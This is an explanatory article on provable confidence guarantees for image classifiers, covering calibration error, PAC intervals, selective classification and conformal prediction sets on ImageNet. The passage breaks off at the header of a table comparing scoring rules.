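# Testing image classifiers that come with provable confidence guarantees: benchmarks, tightness and tradeoffs

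## What does it mean to guarantee a classifier's confidence?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Nearly all modern image classifiers are neural networks, and the score is a by-product of training that may not match how often the network is right. Since about 2017, researchers have developed ways to attach a mathematical guarantee to a network after training. Some of these methods bound how often the answers are right. Others return a short list of labels that contains the right one at a rate the user chooses. All of them work without access to the network's internals, but they require labelled images that the network did not train on and that resemble the ones it will later classify.

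Most of the testing uses ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. It also has a validation set of 50,000 images, which researchers split in different ways. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used 25,000 of them to adjust its networks' confidence and the other 25,000 to test the result. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) split them into sets of 20,000, 5,000 and 25,000. Papers often report top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring label is the recorded one, or top-5 accuracy, the share for which the recorded label is among the five highest. A network's top-5 error rate is never higher than its top-1 error rate and is often far lower, so a guaranteed limit on top-5 error may not hold for top-1 error.

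### Why 95% need not mean 95%

Given a photograph of a fox squirrel, one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, a network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives 1,000 positive numbers that add up to 1. An output of 0.95 for "fox squirrel" has the form of a probability, but Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that nothing ensures softmax outputs are good estimates of probability.

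A network's confidence scores can be too high because of how it is trained. Training penalises the network for giving the recorded label a low probability. Once the network gets almost every training image right, training can reduce the penalty further only by pushing the confidence on those images closer to 1. The network then gives new images the same inflated confidence, but it is right about them less often. Guo and colleagues saw this pattern in their training curves but did not claim to have proved the cause.

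Confidence is calibrated when it matches the observed frequency of being right: of 100 answers given at 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the test images into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of images:

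ECE = Σ over bins of (share of images in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

If 600 of 1,000 images have a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 400 have 0.60 and 0.58, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038, or 3.8%.

The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With three labels and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the top label's confidence is 0.84 at T = 1 and 0.63 at T = 2. The order of the labels does not change, so accuracy stays the same. One chooses the T that gives the recorded labels of held-out images the highest likelihood. In tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the ImageNet ECE of ResNet-152 from 5.48% to 1.86% and that of DenseNet-161 from 6.28% to 1.99%.

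Not all neural networks are overconfident, however. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models and found that the vision transformers of the time were both accurate and well calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found underconfidence in newer networks. Its ConvNeXt model was right on 86.2% of ImageNet images but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016. A user who discounted every score on the assumption that neural networks are overconfident would make such a model's confidence scores less accurate.

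### Why better calibration is not a guarantee

Even an ECE as low as 0.016 can understate the true calibration error, because binning hides some of it. If a bin contains some images whose confidence is too high and others whose confidence is too low, the errors can cancel, and the bin appears perfectly calibrated. Kumar and colleagues proved that the binned error never exceeds the true one, and they constructed cases in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those cases are artificial, but the effect also appears on real images. For a VGG16 network on ImageNet, recalibrated with Platt scaling (a close relative of temperature scaling with two fitted numbers), 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02. Finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. Their main measure squares the gaps before averaging, but they report the same pattern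 for ECE.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that no number of test images is enough to fix this. The result applies when scores vary continuously and the outcome is yes or no, such as whether the top label is right. Suppose a method uses test data to compute an upper bound on the unbinned ECE, and the bound holds with high probability whatever the source of the data. Then, with the same high probability, the bound is at least as large as the average distance between the score and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. For a perfectly calibrated classifier whose scores all lie close to 0.9, that distance is about 0.18, so the best bound such a method can reliably give is about 0.18, even though the true calibration error is zero.

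The same obstacle limits attempts to repair the scores. In that setting, a recalibration method that keeps different scores different, as temperature scaling does, cannot be guaranteed to achieve low ECE for every source of data. Temperature scaling usually works very well on a given network, but there is no proof that it has worked, and the only evidence is a measurement known to underestimate the calibration error.

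A method can avoid this problem by reporting only a limited number of distinct confidence values, one per bin, instead of using a continuous scale. Each value is then a proportion that can be estimated by counting, and the statistics of proportions are well understood. Another solution is to guarantee something other than calibrated scores, such as the error rates or label sets described below.

### The calibration set and its one assumption

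All the guarantees here start from a calibration set, a group of labelled images kept out of training and used to check how the trained network behaves on new images. The set need not be large. Angelopoulos and Bates use about 500 images in their introductory example.

The assumption is that calibration images and future images are drawn in the same way. Usually this means that they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), with each image drawn separately from the same source. Many results need only exchangeability, a weaker condition under which every ordering of the images is equally likely. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, so the fifth card is as likely to be an ace as the first. They are not independent, because each card dealt changes which cards remain.

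A small example shows why this assumption is useful. Suppose each image has a number measuring how badly the network did on it, such as one minus the score of the recorded label, and we have 99 calibration images and one new image. If all 100 are exchangeable and no two numbers tie, the new image is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking from best to worst, so it has exactly a 10% chance of being among the worst ten. This is true however good or bad the network is. Conformal prediction, the main family of methods for building guaranteed sets of labels, uses this fact.

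A random split of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set automatically satisfies exchangeability because the images are assigned at random. This makes it useful for checking whether a method behaves as its theorem predicts, but it is little help in judging whether the assumption will hold for a user's own photographs. If someone calibrates a classifier on ImageNet and then uses it on security camera images, the theorem no longer applies, regardless of the benchmark results.

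*Right* here means "agrees with the recorded label". *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the standard calibration methods all take one label per image as the truth, and the guarantees in this field generally do the same. If the annotator called the fox squirrel a marmot, "marmot" counts as the right answer.

### Three things one can guarantee

Back to the squirrel behind the branch, with its score of 0.95. There are three rather different promises a method could attach to it.

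One kind of guarantee is an interval for the accuracy of the single answer. Park, Li and colleagues (2020) sort calibration images into bins by confidence and count how many answers in each bin are right, in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*. Suppose the squirrel's bin holds 1,000 calibration images, 900 of them correctly labelled. With ten bins and a 5% chance of failure overall, their formula gives an interval from about 0.87 to 0.92. The user would then see the label "fox squirrel" and a statement that answers at this level of confidence are right between 87% and 92% of the time. In this invented example, the network's own confidence of 0.95 lies outside the interval.

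Another kind of guarantee limits the error rate among the images the classifier answers, and lets it decline the rest. This is known as selective classification. The method uses the calibration set to choose a confidence threshold, and the classifier returns "don't know" for any image that falls below it. With a threshold of 0.9, it labels the squirrel but not a blurrier picture at 0.6. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) used this approach to guarantee a top-5 error of at most 2% on ImageNet, with 99.9% probability, but the classifier answered only almost 60% of the images. Top-5 error counts an answer as correct if the recorded label is among the network's first five guesses.

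The remaining possibility is to guarantee that a set of labels contains the recorded one. Instead of "fox squirrel" alone, the user might get "fox squirrel, marmot, weasel", from a method whose sets contain the recorded label for at least 90% of images. That percentage is called the coverage. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, motivate such sets with a doctor who has to rule out stomach cancer even though a stomach ache is the likelier diagnosis. A single best guess, even a well-calibrated one, doesn't show her which other diagnoses remain plausible. The set should be short for a clear image and longer for a confusing one, so its length indicates how uncertain the classification is.

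Each of these guarantees describes a group of images, not this particular squirrel. The interval describes all images in the same confidence bin, the error bound describes all images the classifier answers, and the coverage describes all images together. Sets with 90% coverage can contain the correct label for nearly every easy photograph but for far fewer than 90% of the hard ones, and the guarantee would still be true. The user can't tell from the guarantee whether this squirrel is one of the hard ones.

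### On average, or for the calibration set in hand

There is a second average hidden in some of these promises, over calibration sets. Calibrate the same method on a different random sample and its threshold moves a little, and the true error rate moves with it. Write err(Z) for the true error rate after calibration on the set Z. The basic guarantee of conformal prediction is

average of err(Z) over all possible calibration sets ≤ α,

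where α is the permitted error rate, 10% for a target coverage of 90%. Averaged in this way over both calibration sets and images, the coverage is called marginal. A PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct", has a different form:

probability that err(Z) ≤ ε is at least 1 − δ.

Here ε is the error rate the user will tolerate, and δ is the chance that an unlucky calibration set makes the guarantee false. Geifman and El-Yaniv's result is of this type, with ε = 2% and δ = 0.1%. Park and colleagues' result is also of this type, but it guarantees with probability 1 − δ that every bin's interval contains the true accuracy.

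The difference matters because a user has only one calibration set. A method that achieved 100% coverage on nine calibration sets out of ten, and 0% on the tenth, would satisfy the average guarantee at 90%. A similar failure is possible in full conformal prediction, a variant that reuses the training data instead of a separate calibration set. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates construct a scoring rule for which coverage drops to zero on roughly a fraction α of all datasets. The rule is deliberately contrived and nobody would use it, but it satisfies the theorem.

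Split conformal prediction, the standard version with a separate calibration set, is much more reliable. If the images are i.i.d., its coverage stays near the target for most calibration sets, and setting the target slightly above the coverage one needs turns the average guarantee into a PAC one. Exchangeability alone is not enough for this step, because it does not ensure that a large calibration set resembles its source. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms* (2024) calls the guarantee that is conditional on the data in hand the more appealing of the two, and for a user that seems right. The distinction also affects how to read test results, which are often averages over many random splits (100 in the fox squirrel paper by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues). An average at the 90% target confirms the marginal guarantee, while the spread between splits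 shows how far coverage might fall for an unlucky user.

### Guarantees that exclude nothing

It is easy to give a guarantee that is valid but vacuous, meaning that it is true but gives the user no information. A method that returns all 1,000 ImageNet labels for every photograph has 100% coverage, with no calibration set and no assumptions about the images. As Park and colleagues note, the interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true accuracy. Similarly, a selective classifier that never answers makes no errors.

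Hitting a coverage target exactly also doesn't show that a method is good. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates describe a procedure that returns every label with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. At α = 10% its coverage is exactly 90%, even though it doesn't use the image at all. Low calibration error can be equally uninformative. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a collection that is half cats and half dogs, which makes it perfectly calibrated.

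Guarantees range continuously from vacuous to useful, and where a method falls depends mostly on the network and on how the method uses the network's scores. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that if the scores were random noise, conformal prediction would still deliver its coverage by returning a random selection of labels large enough to contain the right one as often as required. The size of the sets would reveal the problem, but the coverage figure would not.

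Tests therefore need to measure tightness, which is how close a bound lies to the true value or, for prediction sets, how few labels they need at a given coverage. Tightness can vary widely between methods. On ImageNet, with the same ResNeXt-101 network and the same 90% target, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues compared two conformal methods that both met the guarantee almost exactly. The sets averaged 19 labels with one method and 2 with the other.

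## Can the confidence in a single answer be guaranteed?

Two of the guarantees introduced above concern a single label: the interval for its accuracy and the limit on errors among the answered images. Both are calculated much like the results of an opinion poll, by counting the correct answers in a group of calibration images and working out how far the true rate could be from the rate in that sample. A smaller group can match the image at hand more closely, but the smaller sample makes the guarantee looser.

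### An interval for each level of confidence

Park and colleagues use K confidence bins, each with n calibration images, of which the network labels s correctly. If the images are i.i.d., each answer in a bin is independently correct with the same unknown probability, which is the bin's true accuracy. So s follows a binomial distribution, however accurate the network is.

The next step turns each count into a range with the Clopper-Pearson interval, which statisticians have used since 1934. The interval contains every accuracy that would not make the observed count too surprising. Write *a* for the probability with which one interval may fail. The lower end is the accuracy at which s or more correct answers would have a probability of only *a*/2, and the upper end is the accuracy at which s or fewer would. Both ends are quantiles of the Beta distribution, which standard statistics software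 can compute:

lower end = the *a*/2 quantile of Beta(s, n − s + 1)

upper end = the 1 − *a*/2 quantile of Beta(s + 1, n − s)

These formulas use exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation, so the interval is valid even for a bin with very few images.

The last step combines the bins, because the user wants all K intervals to be correct at once, with a failure probability of at most δ. Park and colleagues therefore set *a* = δ/K. Whether or not the failures are related, the chance that at least one interval misses its bin's true accuracy is no more than the sum of the intervals' separate chances of missing (the union bound). That sum is at most K × δ/K = δ.

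If K = 20 and δ = 0.01, each interval has a failure probability of 0.0005, or 0.00025 at each end. Suppose the network classified 900 of 1,000 calibration images correctly in one bin and 45 of 50 in another, so the observed accuracy is 90% in both. The interval runs from about 86.3% to 93.0% for the larger bin and from about 67.9% to 98.9% for the smaller one. The smaller bin has a twentieth of the images, and its interval is more than four times as wide because width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images.

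The union bound widens the intervals much less than spreading the calibration images over many bins does. If the larger bin were the only one, its interval at δ = 0.01 would be about 5 points wide instead of 6.7. Pooling all 20,000 calibration images in a single bin, with an accuracy of about 78%, would give an interval only 1.5 points wide, but every photograph would get the same interval regardless of the network's confidence.

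### One image or the whole bin

Park and colleagues present their intervals as guarantees for individual predictions. They call the quantity inside the interval an image's "true confidence", but define it as the chance that the network is right about a random image from the same bin. The term is misleading because all images in a bin have the same true confidence.

Suppose that half the photographs in the larger bin above are clear, and the network is right on 99% of them, while the other half are cluttered, and it is right on 81%. The accuracy for the whole bin is 90%, which is within the interval from 86.3% to 93.0%, but the accuracy for each kind of photograph is outside that interval. A user who can see that a photograph is cluttered should trust the answer less than the interval suggests. Narrower bins might not help, since a clear photograph and a cluttered one can get exactly the same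 score.

The guarantee also requires the user to fix the bins before counting. A user who tries several sets of bins and keeps the one with the most favorable intervals has computed many more than K intervals, so the union bound no longer covers them all.

### How tight the intervals were on ImageNet

Park and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet101 network with 20,000 calibration images and 10,000 test images from the ImageNet validation set, using 20 equal-width bins and δ = 0.01. The network's raw softmax scores had an ECE of 4.79%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.66% and histogram binning to 0.99%. Histogram binning replaces a confidence score with the share of correct answers among the calibration images in its bin. It therefore uses the same counts as the interval method but gives a single number, with no indication of how far off it might be.

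In every bin, the interval contained the accuracy on the test images. The paper also reports a range for its method's ECE, from 0 to 3.76%. The lower end is the average distance from each bin's test accuracy to the nearest value in its interval, and the upper end is the average distance to the farthest value, both weighted by the number of images in each bin. The range is therefore not a confidence interval for the network's calibration error.

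The lower end of the ECE range is zero because every interval contained the test accuracy. Intervals from 0 to 1 would also have given zero, so this is not evidence of good calibration. The upper end is the ECE if a user always picks the worst value in each interval, and it was below the raw scores' 4.79%. It also implies that the intervals were at most about 7.5 percentage points wide on average, because an interval containing the test accuracy is at most twice as wide as the distance from the accuracy to the farther endpoint.

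That rules out vacuous intervals for most images, but it does not show that the method calibrates better than temperature scaling, whose measured ECE of 1.66% lies well inside the range. Some bins could also still have very wide intervals, because a bin that holds one image in two hundred and has an interval 30 points wide would add at most 0.15 points to the average. A user would learn more from a list of each bin's interval width and share of images than from the combined range.

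A single split into calibration and test images also can't confirm that the intervals fail only 1% of the time. That would take hundreds of splits, and even then the test accuracies would be only estimates. The proof is the evidence for the failure rate, and the experiment mainly shows how wide the intervals are in practice. Some uses need only one end of the interval, as when Park and colleagues later used such bounds to speed up a network and to decide when a simulated robot should stop.

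### Guaranteeing the average calibration error

Another approach is to guarantee a bound on the calibration error of the whole classifier. This guarantee is weaker, because the average error can be low even when one group of images is badly calibrated, but it might require less data. Kumar and colleagues designed the scaling-binning calibrator for this purpose, combining a smooth correction with bins.

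The scaling-binning calibrator splits the calibration set into three parts. It uses the first to fit a simple function that corrects the scores, as in Platt scaling, the second to choose B bins that each receive the same number of images, and the third to compute the average corrected score in each bin. The classifier then reports that average for every image in the bin. Histogram binning instead averages the labels, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. The corrected scores within a bin are usually close together, while each label is either 0 or 1, so the average of the scores is much less noisy.

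To reach a calibration error of ε, histogram binning needs a number of images proportional to B/ε², compared with B + 1/ε² for the combined method, up to logarithmic factors. In tests by Kumar and colleagues on ImageNet, the combined method's calibration error was a fifth of histogram binning's. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, its error was 35% lower than histogram binning's with 1,000 calibration images and 100 bins per class.

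The theorem behind the method is less useful to someone who needs a number. With probability at least 1 − δ, it guarantees

(calibration error)² ≤ 2 × (error of the best function in the family)² + ε².

The theorem explains why the method needs fewer images, but a user can't calculate a limit on the calibration error from it. The user doesn't know how good the best function is, and the required number of images includes a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Kumar and colleagues list a version with explicit constants as future work.

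That requires measuring the error of the finished classifier. This is possible because the classifier reports only B different values, but the obvious estimate is too high. For example, a perfectly calibrated classifier might have 100 bins, all with an accuracy close to 90%, and be tested on 1,000 images spread evenly over them. With only ten images in a bin, the observed accuracy will often be 80% or 100% by chance. The average squared gap between confidence and observed accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.009. Its square root gives an estimated calibration error of about 9.5%, although the true error is zero. This bias is the opposite of the one described earlier, in which errors cancel inside a bin and make the estimate too low.

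The remedy, which comes from weather forecasting, is to subtract from each bin the gap that chance alone would produce. This gap is estimated as ŷ(1 − ŷ)/(n − 1), where ŷ is the observed accuracy and n is the number of test images in the bin. In the example, the correction removes the whole 0.009 on average. Kumar and colleagues proved that, to get within 50% of the squared error, the corrected estimate needs a number of images proportional to √B, while the uncorrected estimate needs a number proportional to B.

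The intervals of Park and colleagues can also give an upper limit on the ECE. Suppose every interval contains the true accuracy of its bin. If a classifier reports 0.90 for the bin with 900 of 1,000 correct, its confidence there differs from the true accuracy by at most 3.7 points. The limit is the average of these worst cases over the bins, weighted by the share of images each will receive. It will usually be looser than a direct estimate of the average, but it holds for any number of images, and the intervals also show which bins are uncertain.

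### Confidence intervals without bins in the classifier

Most users would rather keep their continuous scores than report one value per bin. Recent work gives intervals for the calibration error of classifiers with continuous scores, but all of it requires either an extra assumption or a change to the scores.

*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024; revised July 2026) builds an interval around a corrected estimate similar to the one above. "ℓ₂" means that the gaps are squared before averaging. Building the interval is difficult because the estimate's random error shrinks much faster with more data when the network is calibrated, with a true calibration error of zero, than when it is miscalibrated. The interval allows for both cases. It requires the true accuracy to change smoothly with the score, and it reaches its stated reliability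 only as the number of images grows without limit, so it is approximate for any real test set, unlike a Clopper-Pearson interval.

Sun and colleagues also found that the bootstrap, a common way to get error bars by resampling the test images, gives intervals that contain the true calibration error less often than they should. The problem was worst for networks with a small calibration error, whose makers have the most reason to publish it. They suggest that if their own interval includes zero, a provider can argue that the network is indistinguishable from a calibrated one on the given data. This argument is weak when the test set is small, because the interval will then include zero for many miscalibrated networks too.

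Ordinary ECE poses a further problem because it averages absolute gaps. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) points out that the absolute value has a kink at zero, where standard methods for deriving intervals fail. A well-calibrated network has gaps close to zero nearly everywhere. The paper smooths the kink to obtain intervals, but these too are valid only in the limit of large samples.

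*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) gives upper bounds on the ECE that hold for any sample size. The bounds apply to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a classifier's top label is right. One bound assumes that the true accuracy does not swing up and down too much as the score increases. This assumption is reasonable if higher scores always mean a higher chance of being right, but no finite amount of data can verify it.

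The other bound replaces the assumption with a small amount of random noise. The classifier outputs a random value close to its original score, typically within a few hundredths. This mixes together images with nearly equal scores, so accuracy can't differ sharply between neighbouring scores and can be estimated by averaging over them. The noise avoids the impossibility result for continuous scores, but the bound applies only to the noisy scores. In tests that included a vision transformer on CIFAR images, the noise hardly affected how well the scores separated the two classes.

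Even so, Ciosek and colleagues needed about 10 million labelled examples to bound the calibration error to within about 0.02. The ImageNet validation set, with 50,000 images, is 200 times smaller. In theory the margin shrinks with the cube root of the number of examples, so on ImageNet it would be roughly 0.12, which is more than the measured ECE of any ImageNet network mentioned so far. Such a bound would be valid but too loose to distinguish a well-calibrated network from a poorly calibrated one.

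### Answering only when the error is low enough

Selective classification needs only one confidence threshold, so it avoids estimating many different accuracies. The network's scores have to rank right answers mostly above wrong ones, but they need not be calibrated. If the ranking is poor, the guarantee still holds, but the classifier has to decline more images.

Geifman and El-Yaniv find the threshold by repeated halving. They sort the m calibration images by confidence and start with a cut in the middle, so that the network answers the more confident half. They count the errors, e, among the n images it answers, and find the error rate b that solves

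Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ/k.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of n, and k is the number of steps in the search. The left side is the chance of seeing e errors or fewer if the true error rate were b. Solving for b gives the highest error rate that remains plausible, which is the upper end of a one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for the error rate. If b is below the target, the network can answer more images, and the cut moves to a lower confidence. Otherwise it moves to a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so 25,000 calibration images need 15 steps.

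Dividing δ by k also uses the union bound, but here it is less secure. Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof sketch assumes that no cut depends on the errors, but every cut after the first depends on the error counts at earlier ones, so the search could have reached many more than k thresholds. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) avoids this by listing the candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration labels and dividing δ by the length of the list.

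On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 25,000 images each for the search and for testing, with δ = 0.001. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 network.

| Target error | Top-1: answer rate | Top-1: error on test images | Top-5: answer rate | Top-5: error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% | 59.4% | 1.89% |
| 5% | 48.8% | 4.74% | 88.5% | 4.64% |
| 10% | 65.0% | 9.88% | not reported | not reported |
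| 20% | 86.8% | 19.55% | not reported | not reported |

The well-known figure of 2% error with about 60% of images answered is the top-5 result in the first row. VGG-16, an older network, answered 53.5% of the images at the same target. ResNet-50 answered only about 26% when its single best label had to be right, which is what most people would expect from a classifier that returns one answer.

The error rate depends partly on the choice of confidence score. The results above use the largest softmax output. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried running the network many times with some of its connections randomly switched off and measuring how much the output varies. When the classifier answered 60% of the images, the top-1 error was about 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with the alternative, which takes more computation.

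The error rate among the answered images can be low even when some answers are riskier than others. When the target in the table rises from 5% to 10%, the network answers another 16% of all images. Judging by the test errors, it gets about a quarter of these wrong. They are the images just above the new threshold, and the network's lower error rate on the easier images keeps the average below 10%. The intervals of Park and colleagues would reveal this difference, because images near the threshold would fall into different bins from the most confident ones.

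### Checking the 2% guarantee

The paper's table lists a bound of 2.00% for the 2% result, which does not match the formula. The network answered 59.4% of about 25,000 calibration images, or roughly 14,800, and got 1.81% of those wrong, about 269 errors. With δ = 0.001 and 15 steps, the binomial equation gives an upper bound of about 2.3%, and even without dividing δ by 15, the bound is about 2.2%.

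If the true error rate were 2%, a sample of this size would contain 269 errors or fewer about 5% of the time. The data therefore support the 2% limit with about 95% confidence, not the 99.9% that Geifman and El-Yaniv report, and only if the threshold was fixed in advance. The top-1 result at the same target has a similar discrepancy, since about 105 errors in 6,500 answers again give a bound near 2.3%.

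The mistake has a limited practical effect. The classifier's error on the separate test images was 1.89%, which is still below 2%. Interpolating between the rows of the paper's table suggests that a threshold with a correct 99.9% guarantee would answer about 54% of the images instead of 59%. But the example shows that one should recompute a guarantee from the error counts where a paper provides them, since a low test error doesn't rule out a mistake in the claimed failure probability.

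The choice of formula can matter more than this discrepancy. Hoeffding's inequality, a popular alternative, accounts for the number of images but not for the fact that rare errors vary less than common ones. For the same classifier and the same 269 errors, it therefore gives a looser bound of about 3.6%, compared with 2.3% from the binomial equation.

### Newer tests

People often skip the bound and choose the threshold at which the error rate on the calibration set just meets the target. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) criticises those who then describe the system as "risk-controlled". With such a threshold, sampling error will put the true error rate above the target for a large share of calibration sets.

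Yet this simple rule did rather well in an ImageNet experiment by Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. He used a ResNet-152 network, 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90% among the answered images. Over 100 random samples, the rule's accuracy averaged just below 90%. The two findings are compatible, because an average this close to the target still leaves the accuracy too low for many individual calibration sets.

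Angelopoulos also worked out how to keep the average error within the target. Standard theory does not cover this case, because raising the threshold can remove a correct answer and so increase the error rate among the rest. He measures stability, meaning how much the resulting error changes when a single image is left out of the calibration set. Making the target stricter by that amount guarantees the average error. In the ImageNet experiment the adjustment was 0.006, so the method aimed for an error of 9.4% instead of 10%, and the average accuracy came out slightly above 90%. The adjustment is itself estimated from resampled calibration data, and a proof that this estimate is reliable remains future work.

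He compared both rules with a PAC method, Learn-then-Test, at δ = 0.1. Learn-then-Test was much more conservative, and its results varied more between samples. He allowed a failure probability a hundred times larger than Geifman and El-Yaniv did, but used far fewer images. A user who will calibrate once and rely on the result has good reason to accept the PAC method's lower answer rate, while an operator who recalibrates every week and cares about the total number of errors over the year may do better with the guarantee on the average.

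Gogulapati tested the PAC version on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network that classified 92.9% of the test images correctly. He fixed 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration set size in advance and required all their bounds to hold simultaneously with 95% probability. With 1,000 calibration images, a target error of 5% and the best score, the network answered on 84.8% of the test images with an error of 2.05%.

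The gap between 5% and 2.05% arises because the guarantee has to hold with a small calibration set and a long list of candidates. With about 850 answered calibration images, the bound stays below 5% only if the network gets about 20 or fewer of them wrong, an error rate of 2.4%. The threshold has to be strict enough to achieve that. Using a more elaborate score, which also included the distance between an image and typical members of its predicted class, the classifier answered only 80.6% of images. The 5% target could not be certified using that score with 250 calibration images, so the classifier would have had to decline every image.

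Both experiments used residual networks, a design from 2015, and neither included a vision transformer. A more accurate network can meet the easier targets without declining any images. For example, the ConvNeXt model that Hekler and colleagues tested is wrong on 13.8% of ImageNet images, so it could answer every image and still meet a 20% error target, whereas ResNet-50 had to decline 13%. At a 2% target, its answer rate would depend on how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones, which accuracy and ECE do not measure.

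## How small can a guaranteed set of labels be?

Geifman and El-Yaniv's ResNet-50 had to decline about three quarters of the ImageNet photographs to keep its top-1 error at 2%. A method that returns prediction sets declines no photographs, but maintains its guarantee by returning more labels when the network's uncertainty is high. How many more depends heavily on how the method scores each label.

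### From scores to sets

Split conformal prediction starts with a score for how badly a label fits an image. The simplest score is one minus the label's softmax output. After fixing the scoring rule, one computes the score of the recorded label for each of the n calibration images and sorts the results. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For a new image, the prediction set contains every label that scores at or below the threshold.

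Suppose there are 19 calibration images and the target coverage is 90%. Then k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so the threshold is the second-largest score. If the three largest scores are 0.83, 0.88 and 0.97, the threshold is 0.88, and a label enters the set if its softmax output is at least 0.12. For a new photograph, the network might give 0.55 to "fox squirrel", 0.20 to "marmot", 0.10 to "weasel" and 0.05 to "hare", and spread the remaining 0.10 over the other 996 ImageNet labels. The prediction set is then "fox squirrel, marmot". If the network gave 0.97 to "fox squirrel" for a clearer photograph, the set would contain only that label.

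The proof of coverage extends the ranking argument for exchangeable images. The set contains the new image's recorded label exactly when that label's score is at or below the threshold. If no two scores tie, this happens exactly when the score is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores, counting the new image with the calibration images. Every rank is equally likely, so

coverage = k / (n + 1).

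Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, the coverage is at least 1 − α. Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so the coverage also stays below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For a 90% target, the coverage with 19 calibration images is 18/20, exactly 90%, and with 20,000 it exceeds the target by less than 0.005 percentage points. Without the "+ 1" in the formula for k, 100 calibration images would give k = 90 and a coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, which is below the target.

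Ties between scores can only raise the coverage, so the lower bound still holds, but the coverage may exceed the upper bound. Ties are common when the score takes few values, as a label's rank does. Many methods therefore add a random element to the score, which changes a set by at most one label.

The proof requires a scoring rule that does not depend on the calibration images. In their ImageNet tests, Angelopoulos and colleagues fitted a softmax temperature on the calibration set and then used the same images to choose the threshold. This violates the requirement, but a single number fitted to 20,000 images can hardly affect the result. The guarantee is also marginal; PAC prediction sets use the same scores with a more cautious threshold.

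Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, argues that papers need not report coverage as an evaluation metric, since it can deviate from the target only by chance or because of a faulty implementation. Coverage is still worth checking to catch faulty implementations.

### Four ways to score a label

The score of one minus the softmax output goes by several names, including THR (for "threshold") and LAC (for "least ambiguous set-valued classifier"). If the softmax outputs were the true probabilities, THR would give the smallest possible average set size. Adding a label to a set always makes it one label larger, but raises the coverage in proportion to that label's probability. To reach 90% coverage with the smallest average set size, one would therefore include the most probable labels first, across all images, and stop once the coverage is high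 enough. This is equivalent to applying the same probability cut-off to every image.

Sometimes no label reaches the cut-off, and the set is empty. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the literature considers such sets undesirable. Empty sets appear when the network is more accurate than the target requires. In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, Dabah and Tirer (2024) used a network that was right on 94.6% of CIFAR-10 images. At a 90% target, its THR sets averaged 0.91 labels, so some images got no label.

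Adaptive prediction sets (APS), a method from 2020, adds up the softmax outputs of the labels, starting with the most probable. A label's score is the running total when the method reaches it. If the softmax outputs were true probabilities, stopping at a total of 0.90 would give about 90% coverage for each image as well as on average. Because they are not, the threshold is set using the calibration set, and it might have to be 0.93 to reach 90% coverage.

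The regularised version, RAPS, is the method that Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed. It adds a penalty for labels far down the list:

RAPS score = running total + λ × (rank − k_reg), for ranks above k_reg.

The penalty is zero up to rank k_reg and then rises at a rate set by λ. *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (Huang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) introduces sorted adaptive prediction sets (SAPS), which go further by ignoring every softmax output except the largest. The top label's score is its softmax output, and each rank after that adds a fixed amount λ.

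The table gives the scores for the squirrel photograph, with λ = 0.1 for RAPS and SAPS and k_reg = 2. It leaves out the random element that APS, RAPS and SAPS normally use.

| Label | Softmax output | THR | APS | RAPS | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
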